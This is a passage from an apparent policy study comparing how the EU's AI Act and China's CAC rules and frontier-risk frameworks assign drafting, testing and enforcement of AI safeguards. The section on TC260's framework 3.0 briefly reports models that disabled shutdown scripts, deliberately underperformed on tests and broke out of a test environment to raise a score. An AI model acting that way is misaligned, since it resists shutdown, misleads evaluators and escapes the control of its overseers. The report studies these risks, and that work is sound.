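The American-law view correctly predicted that public bodies would make the rules binding and enforce them, but it also predicted that they would control testing, which they do not. The mandate explanation also fails on testing, because the AI Office has had explicit authority over dangerous capabilities since August 2026 and still relies on developers' tests. The knowledge explanation fits the testing better but only partly fits the drafting, where outsiders wrote a detailed procedure but left the thresholds to the companies.

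None of the three explanations accounts for staffing. The AI Office has the legal right to test any frontier model on the European market, but only about 40 people to do the testing. If the Commission hires many more evaluators and they begin to test models routinely, developers' remaining control will look like a result of small budgets. The knowledge explanation will be much stronger if a well-staffed office still depends on developers' results.

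## Who produces present-harm safeguards under the same European law

Most of the AI Act concerns present harm. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions on others, such as hiring and lending, and requires labels on AI-generated content. As with the rules for the most capable models, legislators made these duties binding, public bodies are responsible for enforcing them, and companies do most of the testing. But legislators themselves decided more of the content of the present-harm rules, and many of the national enforcement authorities are not ready.

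### Banned practices

The European Commission proposed four bans in 2021, and Parliament and the national governments had doubled that number by the time they adopted the Act. The Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, now lists nine, including bans on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. Eight took effect in February 2025, six months before the duties for the most capable models began. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December 2026.

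Legislators decided how much risk is acceptable for these uses, whereas they left that decision to developers for frontier models. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, even if the software company has tested the product carefully. The Commission's guidelines, which are soft law, add detail and practical examples. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on AI models.

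### High-risk uses and the standards behind them

The Act permits high-risk uses if they meet certain conditions. The Commission's examples of such uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI in products such as surgical robots. Legislators wrote the conditions in general terms, covering areas such as risk management, technical documentation and the quality of training data.

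Harmonised standards are supposed to turn those terms into instructions that an engineer can follow. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. National standards bodies send experts to the drafting committees, and many of those experts work for companies, so businesses help write the detail of anti-discrimination rules as well as frontier rules. Companies are co-authors at most, however, because the Commission can decline to recognise a finished standard, and without that recognition the standard gives companies no legal protection. The Commission can also issue its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

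The standards are late, which the European Union's amending law gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### A hiring tool from statute to inspector

If a German software company sells a program that ranks job applicants from their CVs, the Act classes the program as high-risk. The company must therefore reduce the risk of discrimination until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The company makes that judgement first, much as a frontier developer does under its own risk tiers.

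To find out whether the program ranks ethnic minorities lower, the company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law normally restricts. The Act lets the company use such data if nothing else will reveal the bias, but it must keep the data under strict security and delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to employers who use high-risk tools. A harmonised standard would set out how to carry out the check, and a company that followed it would be legally presumed to have complied. Without a standard, the company must work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires.

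The company then assesses its own product. The Future of Life Institute explains that some biometric systems need outside assessment, as does AI in products that already require it under other EU laws. Hiring and credit tools don't need an outside assessor.

Some users, such as public employers and banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system and report the result to the national authority. The AI Office drafted the form for this assessment with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on the form until 15 January 2027.

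The German government's draft law would put the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, in charge of inspections. In June 2026 the draft still had to pass both chambers of parliament. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, such an inspector can read the company's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority. German equality bodies can obtain the program's documentation through the authority. This access matters because a telecoms regulator has little experience of discrimination at work.

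If OpenAI built the same program on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it instead. The Office has sole authority over systems that companies build on their own models, with some exceptions that do not include hiring tools. The employer using the program would still answer to the German authority. Authority over credit scoring is divided differently, because national financial supervisors continue to oversee banks' own systems.

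None of these duties applies until 2 December 2027. Even then, a program already on the market is exempt unless the company significantly changes its design, and the company can keep selling new copies of the unchanged version. Programs intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until the duties apply, an applicant rejected by a biased program must rely on older equality and data-protection law.

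### Labels on AI content

The labelling duties began on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is a deepfake.

As with frontier models, the statute sets the duties and a voluntary code supplies the detail. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories. OpenAI marks its output with a record of origin attached to the file and with SynthID, an invisible watermark from its rival Google DeepMind. Only developers can build a mark into what their models produce, so they supply technology for a present-harm safeguard too. The Commission must still assess the code, and it can write common rules if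 it finds the code inadequate.

Enforcement is divided as it is for hiring tools. The AI Office can act against OpenAI if ChatGPT's output carries no mark, but a national authority is responsible for enforcement against a company that uses ChatGPT to make a deepfake and publishes it without a label.

### Who pressed for the delay and the new ban

Business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the Act in 2025, and in November of that year the Commission proposed a shorter delay. The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit moved by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to August 2028. According to the amending law, the reasons for the delay were the missing standards and governments that were slow to set up their authorities.

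Parliament and the national governments accepted the delay but changed its terms. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the dates in the Commission's version as the latest possible ones, and Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that legislators made them fixed dates. Legislators also restored a duty the Commission had wanted to drop, which requires a company to register a system in a public database if it decides that the system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Without registration, outsiders would find it hard to learn that a company had exempted itself.

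The Commission had also proposed giving providers of existing systems until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, but legislators shortened this to 2 December 2026. Makers of AI-enabled machinery fared better because legislators, after one of the main disputes in the negotiations, moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must now write equivalent rules under machinery law.

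Legislators added the ban on sexual images to the Commission's proposal after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### How regulators responded to Grok

In late December 2025 xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, which is built into the social network X. According to *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. The Commission's spokesperson called the content "clearly illegal".

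The AI Act had no explicit ban on such a tool, so regulators turned to older laws. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February Ireland's data-protection authority, which supervises X because the company's European base is in Dublin, opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data. Neither regulator needed a statute on generative AI, and AI Forensics could document the harm without privileged access to the model.

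This supports the mandate explanation. The Federal Trade Commission also used an older power against Rite Aid, so reliance on inherited mandates is not peculiar to the United States. In both places, regulators acted after people had been hurt.

The new ban is meant to work earlier. It prohibits selling a system designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this. A system does not break the law just because it can generate nudity.

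The law's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Frontier developers use some of the same methods against bioweapons risk. Legislators decided which harm was unacceptable, but developers choose the defences, and regulators judge them against the state of the art in the industry. The law also protects testers who generate illegal material to check compliance, as far as national law allows.

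The AI Office alone will enforce the ban against Grok, because the chatbot is part of a very large platform. The office should start from the risk assessments that X must already do under platform law. But regulators need the company's consent to use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other, so they may have to do some investigative work twice.

### How many countries were ready

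Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one authority to supervise AI systems and at least one to approve the outside assessors. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 had named both, twelve had named one or announced plans, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

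Official figures are similar. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found only eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March, and three of those designations still awaited final adoption. The Commission can start legal proceedings against governments that miss the deadline.

The institute's count of nine ready countries may be too high. It includes Denmark because a 2025 law named the country's authorities, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the Danish government had not settled who would supervise the labelling duties. A bill to settle this had lapsed when the country held an election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Danish companies still had to obey the rules,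 and their trade association objected that no authority was ready to advise them.

The authorities also differ widely between countries. Ireland divided supervision among 15 existing bodies, while Cyprus gave all of it to its communications commissioner. Hungary chose a government minister, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that these authorities act independently.

All 27 countries have, however, named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data-protection authorities. This was easier because those bodies already existed and had their own powers. The authorities that countries were late to name had to take on new duties, which in many countries required a new law.

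### Whether the same hands produce both kinds

| | Banned practices | High-risk uses | Labels | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the duties | EU legislators | EU legislators | EU legislators | EU legislators |
| Who supplies the detail | Commission guidelines | Standards bodies, including company experts, and the Commission | A code, Commission guidelines and developers' own technology | A code by independent experts, and developers' own risk tiers |
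| Who tests first | Mostly the company | The company, with outside assessors for some systems | The company | The developer, with some outside evaluators |
| Who enforces | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Start date | February 2025; December 2026 for sexual images | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026; December 2026 for marks on existing systems | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |

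Largely the same groups produce both kinds of safeguard at three of the four stages. Legislators made both kinds binding, companies do most of the routine testing, and public bodies enforce them. Drafting still differs, because frontier developers write their own risk tiers, while legislators decided what to ban and what people must be told. The split therefore counts as altered in the European Union, but only narrowly, since makers of hiring tools also judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

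Companies will test their own hiring software, even though public bodies have dealt with job discrimination for decades. This weakens the explanation that developers test their own frontier models because they know more than public bodies do. European law lets manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves, so legislators may have extended this method to frontier models. Superior knowledge could still explain why developers set the thresholds.

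Enforcement is more centralised for catastrophic risk. Frontier developers face a single regulator, the AI Office, whose main powers have been in force since August. Most companies that sell or use AI for hiring, lending or teaching will face national authorities, some of which do not exist yet. The AI Office is small, but it did not have to wait for 27 governments to set it up. Its newer powers over AI systems are less settled because the procedure for using them is still a draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* calls for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

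The timing in Europe is almost the reverse of that in the United States, where courts and agencies were enforcing present-harm law while frontier safeguards were still voluntary. The Commission can already fine a developer for failing to assess systemic risk, but nobody can yet fine a company under the AI Act for failing to check its hiring tool for bias.

The comparison also treats the systemic-risk rules as catastrophic-risk safeguards, a category they only partly fit. The Commission's list of systemic risks, which *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) quotes, includes "threats to fundamental rights" as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A frontier model that discriminated on a very large scale could therefore fall under the same duty as one that helped make a weapon. Because that duty alone cannot show a split, the clearest European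 evidence on catastrophic risk comes from the parts of the code on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

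## Who writes China's rules on AI content and companions

China has no general AI statute. Its binding rules are narrow measures, each covering one technology or use, and most come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this narrow approach "small-incision". The CAC writes the measures, basing them on older laws about cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and sometimes issues them jointly with other ministries. The national legislature does not vote on them.

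In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary on draft rules for AI companions, the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) thought the CAC had to borrow authority from other laws because there was no AI statute. The draft named eight of these laws, including the Civil Code and a regulation protecting minors online. The CAC uses its older powers to write general rules in advance, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission used its existing mandate against Rite Aid only after people had been hurt.

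### One technology at a time

| Subject of the measure | In force | What it covers | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Video feeds, search rankings, shopping suggestions | Let users turn off personalisation; no unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Text, voices, images and video that AI generates or alters | Verify users' identities; mark synthetic content |
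| Generative AI | August 2023 | Chatbots and other generators open to the public | Use lawful training data; prevent discriminatory or unlawful output; handle complaints |
| Labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content and the platforms that distribute it | Add a visible label and a hidden marker in the file's data |
| Companion services | July 2026 | AI that simulates a personality and offers continuous emotional interaction | Limit minors' use; intervene when a user is in danger |

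A company that offers an AI companion must follow the new companion rules as well as the earlier rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

China's labelling duties began eleven months before the European Union's. China put the technical detail in a mandatory national standard, while the EU used a voluntary code. Chinese platforms must also check uploads for the hidden marker and warn viewers when they find it.

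### What the companion rules require

The CAC and four other government bodies, including the police ministry, issued the companion rules on 10 April 2026. Officials were worried about emotional dependence, especially among children. People's Daily cites a 2025 China Youth and Children Research Center survey of more than 8,500 pupils. Over 60 percent had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them.

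Under the rules described in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a company may not offer a virtual partner or virtual relative to anyone under 18. It needs a parent's consent to offer any other companion service to a child under 14. It must also identify minors and move them to a restricted mode that lets parents block particular characters, limit spending and see a summary of the child's use.

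Other duties also protect adults. The service must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and stop promptly when they ask to leave. If a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It may not use sensitive personal information from conversations to train a model unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it.

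Some apps changed quickly. People's Daily found that EVE and MoMood now require identity checks and that some platforms lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told the paper that pop-up reminders alone do not prove that a company has done its duty, because the product may still be designed to encourage dependence.

### How the draft changed

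The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments by email and post until 25 January, according to 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), the regulator's notice. The best-documented change was to the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was contemplating suicide. The final version instead requires "necessary intervention measures", which a company could presumably automate in part.

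The final rules are also narrower. The draft covered any product that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with users. The final text covers only those whose emotional interaction is continuous, and it exempts customer service, work assistants and educational tools. The draft also banned simulating an elderly user's relatives, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, but the final text drops that ban.

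These changes made compliance easier. Concordia AI observes in its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the CAC removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. But child protection became stricter, with the ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors and the consent rule for under-14s. This pattern suggests that the CAC listened to industry about cost and feasibility but did not let companies set the aims. The evidence is circumstantial because it doesn't show who asked for which change.

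Companies and researchers can also help shape the rules through technical standards. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recently set up a working group on AI safety and admitted Concordia AI as a member. More standards work is coming for AI companions. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said the companion rules still needed supporting standards and more detailed supervision (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

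Academics also write their own proposals. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final companion rules for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable users by a single criterion. They want regulators to consider a user's mental condition as well. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted a general AI law, and in May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. No official draft has appeared, and two state media articles in April argued against a unified law for now.

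### One chatbot from filing to removal

A Beijing company that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot must file it with the CAC through the Beijing office if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A company that only connects its app to someone else's filed model just has to register the app with the local office. Algorithms are filed separately through the CAC's website. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explained that for synthetic media, the algorithm filing duty falls on both the company that runs a service and the one that supplies its technology.

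The company first assesses its own model. TC260 published the technical requirements in 2024, and they later became a national standard. They list 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. On a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

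Two smaller sets of at least 500 questions test when the chatbot refuses. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A chatbot therefore cannot pass by refusing every question about China. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Legal 500 notes that regulators widely refer to such standards when judging compliance.

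Officials then review the application. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC staff tested the models with batches of questions and examined the training data, and that one company needed a second attempt and several months to pass. No American law on frontier models includes such a review.

After launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number and label what the chatbot produces. If it later adds a virtual friend, it must carry out a new safety assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provincial office reviews these reports on paper every year and can inspect a company on site. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

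Scrutiny continues after a service passes these checks. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) records that a national cybersecurity centre cited 35 apps, including two well-known chatbots, for collecting more personal data than users had authorised or the service needed.

### How many filings and what penalties

The number of filed generative AI services has grown about twentyfold in less than three years. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Only one of the 133 services added in September and October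 was a companion. These totals leave out applicants who failed or gave up.

Chinese officials enforce the rules through campaigns. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported a four-month drive against AI misuse, including checks that models were properly registered. In the first phase, Xinhua reported in July, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, such as websites, apps and agents, and removed over six million items of content. In the second, it reported in September, they removed another 5.61 million items, penalised 49,000 accounts and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 dealt with about 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*.

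Neither official account of the 2026 campaign gives a total for fines. Where no other law sets a penalty, the companion rules allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. A large company could easily pay these fines and would probably lose far more if ordered to stop the service.

Companies do much of the daily policing. During the campaign, the CAC set the priorities and told platforms to clean up. Huawei added a check on filings and labels to its app store, and the developer MiniMax blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

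### What courts and complaints add

Chinese courts mostly apply existing law to AI, as American courts do. According to Legal 500, the Beijing Internet Court found that a companion app had infringed a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission. In other cases, courts protected people whose voices had been cloned and held a platform responsible for a defamatory answer from its AI search.

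The Hangzhou Internet Court limited what users can claim when a chatbot simply gets something wrong. It treated generative AI as a service, not a product, so a provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court expects providers to take reasonable steps to improve accuracy, correct errors and explain the technology's limits. Through these rulings, courts compensate individuals and add some detail to companies' duties, but they had little role in writing the main rules.

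People can complain to the company, which must set a deadline for its reply, or to the CAC, which in 2026 opened a channel for reports about AI. Jiangsu province's office used its own channel to collect tips on five kinds of violation, including missing labels and the deliberate contamination of training data. Public complaints help officials find violations, but a complainant depends on an official to act, whereas Megan Garcia could sue Character.AI herself.

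### Separating censorship from protection

The CAC's measures protect users and censor political speech in the same articles. The companion rules ban content that incites subversion of the state, violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that it rejects. The same list bans the emotional manipulation of users and content that encourages suicide. One item covers both state secrets and personal privacy.

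Political control also affects which services the CAC examines and what it looks for. A company must file its chatbot with the CAC because the service could sway public opinion, whether or not it could hurt users. The first group of risks in the test standard is also political. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) argues that political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and run.

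A ban on criticising the state should not count as a present-harm safeguard, because it does not address a harm such as fraud, discrimination or injury to children. The fairest method is to count each provision separately. The companion rules still qualify under this method, because most of the duties they impose concern dependence, minors, self-harm and personal data. The provisions on subversion and core values belong to neither category.

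Some provisions are hard to classify because they can both protect people and help officials control speech. Identity checks can keep children away from virtual partners, but they also make it easier to trace what adults say. A ban on false information can stop a fake disaster video that frightens elderly people, but also silence an accurate report that officials dislike. Even the clearly protective rules may reflect official ideas about how people should live. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. It finds that the American laws leave the form of an AI relationship to the user and step in mainly over suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese draft treated users as vulnerable and tried to build social values into the product.

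The enforcement totals are even harder to divide. The typical cases officials listed from the campaign's second phase included accounts that used AI to make mocking versions of the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, as well as accounts that impersonated celebrities or made disturbing videos aimed at children. The totals combine all of these, so the 5.61 million removals don't measure how well China protects users.

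Removing the political provisions leaves fewer present-harm safeguards but doesn't change who produced them, because the CAC and its partner ministries wrote the rules on children as well as those on subversion. China's censorship system does affect how far the Chinese case applies elsewhere. The CAC could examine chatbots early partly because it already had the staff and legal powers to police online speech. A government without a censorship system would have to build that capacity for another purpose.

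### Who holds each stage for present harm

Government agencies draft the rules. Companies and scholars comment on drafts and help write standards, and the change to the suicide rule suggests that industry's concerns influence the outcome, but the CAC decides the final text. The CAC and other ministries make the rules binding and enforce them. For testing, the company runs the first assessment, officials review it before launch, and app stores and inspectors check again later.

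In the United States, these stages are split among legislators, agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, and developers can challenge the rules in court. None of the Chinese cases that Legal 500 describes challenges a CAC measure. The CAC reviews public chatbots before anyone can use them, while American officials rarely test a product before release.

China therefore resembles the United States on safeguards against present harm, since public bodies control most of the work in both countries. Chinese officials control more of it, and control it earlier. All three explanations of the split fit this result, because none implies that developers would control these safeguards. The explanations differ on China's safeguards against catastrophic risk, where the CAC's long experience with content helps it much less.

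## Who writes China's frontier-risk frameworks

Chinese officials write about both catastrophic risk and present harm, but only their rules on present harm bind companies. Their main text on catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has updated every September since 2024. A state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise wrote more detailed thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are also non-binding.

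### What TC260 says about weapons and loss of control

TC260 works under the CAC, the regulator behind the binding rules on chatbots and companions. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the CAC guided the drafting of version 2.0 and that TC260 published it with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC. The framework's acknowledgments name universities, laboratories, government-linked institutes and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Developers contributed, but the regulator's bodies issued the text. Companies also took part in version 3.0, alongside the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

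TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was written partly for a diplomatic purpose, to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, covered catastrophic risks in much more depth. In it, TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because terrorists might obtain that knowledge through AI systems that retrieve documents. It advised developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data.

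Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. TC260 worried that a flaw in such a model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. The only technical remedy it proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. TC260 was more concrete about loss of control. It wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

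TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds an appendix on AI agents and cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately did badly on tests. It also mentions a model that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve its score, which resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face. TC260 warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control. It criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models because one company designs them alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

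That is an official objection to the arrangement behind the American split, but TC260 cannot change that arrangement through this document. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng explained that version 3.0 is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark. TC260 grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer describe the version 2.0 grading as still rather high-level, and TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt it. A developer would need a more exact grading to decide whether to release a particular model.

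### The red and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published more exact limits in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer near a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

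One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from how earlier models improved with scale. Before release, it tests the model on standard question sets about hazardous biology and laboratory research, and it keeps monitoring the model afterwards. The procedure resembles that of an American safety framework, but it is meant as an example for all developers rather than as one company's promise.

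The two organisations have since produced version 2.0, with red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues adopt the same lines for open-weight models in the companion guidance that Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI, but they want a different margin of safety. It depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope. They recommend more cautious triggers for tests before release because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

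Their list of risks leaves out loss of control because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This choice is debatable, since the companion guidance itself stresses that developers cannot monitor or roll back downloaded copies, and monitoring and rollback would both help a company contain a model that had escaped control.

### What the tests found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports tests of models against these thresholds. The 2025 edition covers seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The February 2026 edition uses a harder cyber test, with 32 environments, to check whether a model can carry out an attack on its own.

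The reassuring cyber result of 2025 is now out of date. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in an August 2026 headline that risk indices on Concordia's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 that month, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares it with American models.

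State-linked testers have found problems too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says nine were medium-risk and four were in lower categories. Zhang and colleagues report that two were high-risk, and that one concern was how often the models helped non-professionals produce complete attack code. Most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so the public can't tell which company needs to improve.

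Open weights make this kind of outside testing easier, because evaluators can download a model without asking its developer for access. But CAICT and the laboratory measure what a model can do; they have no mandate to check whether a company has kept its safety promises, and they can't stop a release.

### What Chinese developers promised and published

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, test them throughout their life and fix weaknesses promptly. A July 2025 update added a commitment to assess misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

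Five companies that had not signed in 2024 joined the second round, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was absent. Even the companies' voluntary promises came through a state-backed organisation. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote its own framework before any official asked for one.

Few Chinese companies have published evidence that they keep these promises. In a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but did not disclose those evaluations. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as treating safety mainly as compliance. If so, they have little reason to publish tests that no regulator requires.

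Z.AI has gone further than most. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to scan open-source software for bugs, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The delay resembles the staged release of Anthropic's Mythos, but unlike a closed developer, Z.AI cannot keep restricting access after the release.

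Z.AI and Concordia AI do not present their joint guidance as a list of what Z.AI itself will do. A reader therefore could not use it to show that Z.AI had broken a promise, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI's framework.

Other signs of change include a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, another Chinese model, both mentioned in Concordia AI's headlines from October 2026. Much of the English-language evidence on Chinese frontier safety comes from Concordia AI. It also co-writes the frameworks and runs tests, so it has an interest in showing that they matter. But its survey of unpublished evaluations reflects poorly on Chinese developers, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply promote them.

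### An association and two ministries

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the French AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name, which translates as a "research network" on AI development and safety, describes its work more accurately.

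The association convened the session at which companies updated their commitments in July 2025, but it has no regulatory power and cannot inspect a model or penalise a company. Its diplomatic role may also shrink. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework names the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation.

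In China, the CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology compete for influence over AI safety. The CAC has TC260, CNCERT and the annual framework. The ministry has CAICT, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says is central to standards, safety evaluations and the companies' commitments. Geopolitechs argues that the annual framework lets the CAC keep its influence even when it isn't issuing new binding rules.

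The two sides don't always give risks the same weight. TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle in September 2025, while a CAICT report two months later ranked it a medium-to-low priority. Their work also overlaps. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, CNCERT warned that it could delete important data, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a separate warning about unauthorised operations. Officials restricted OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security.

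The OpenClaw episode shows that the government can act quickly despite the duplication. But the duplication may make a permanent rule harder to agree on, because whichever ministry issued it would gain authority over frontier models. This is an inference, and there is little direct public evidence that a dispute between ministries has blocked a rule.

### Whether a state-funded laboratory is the state

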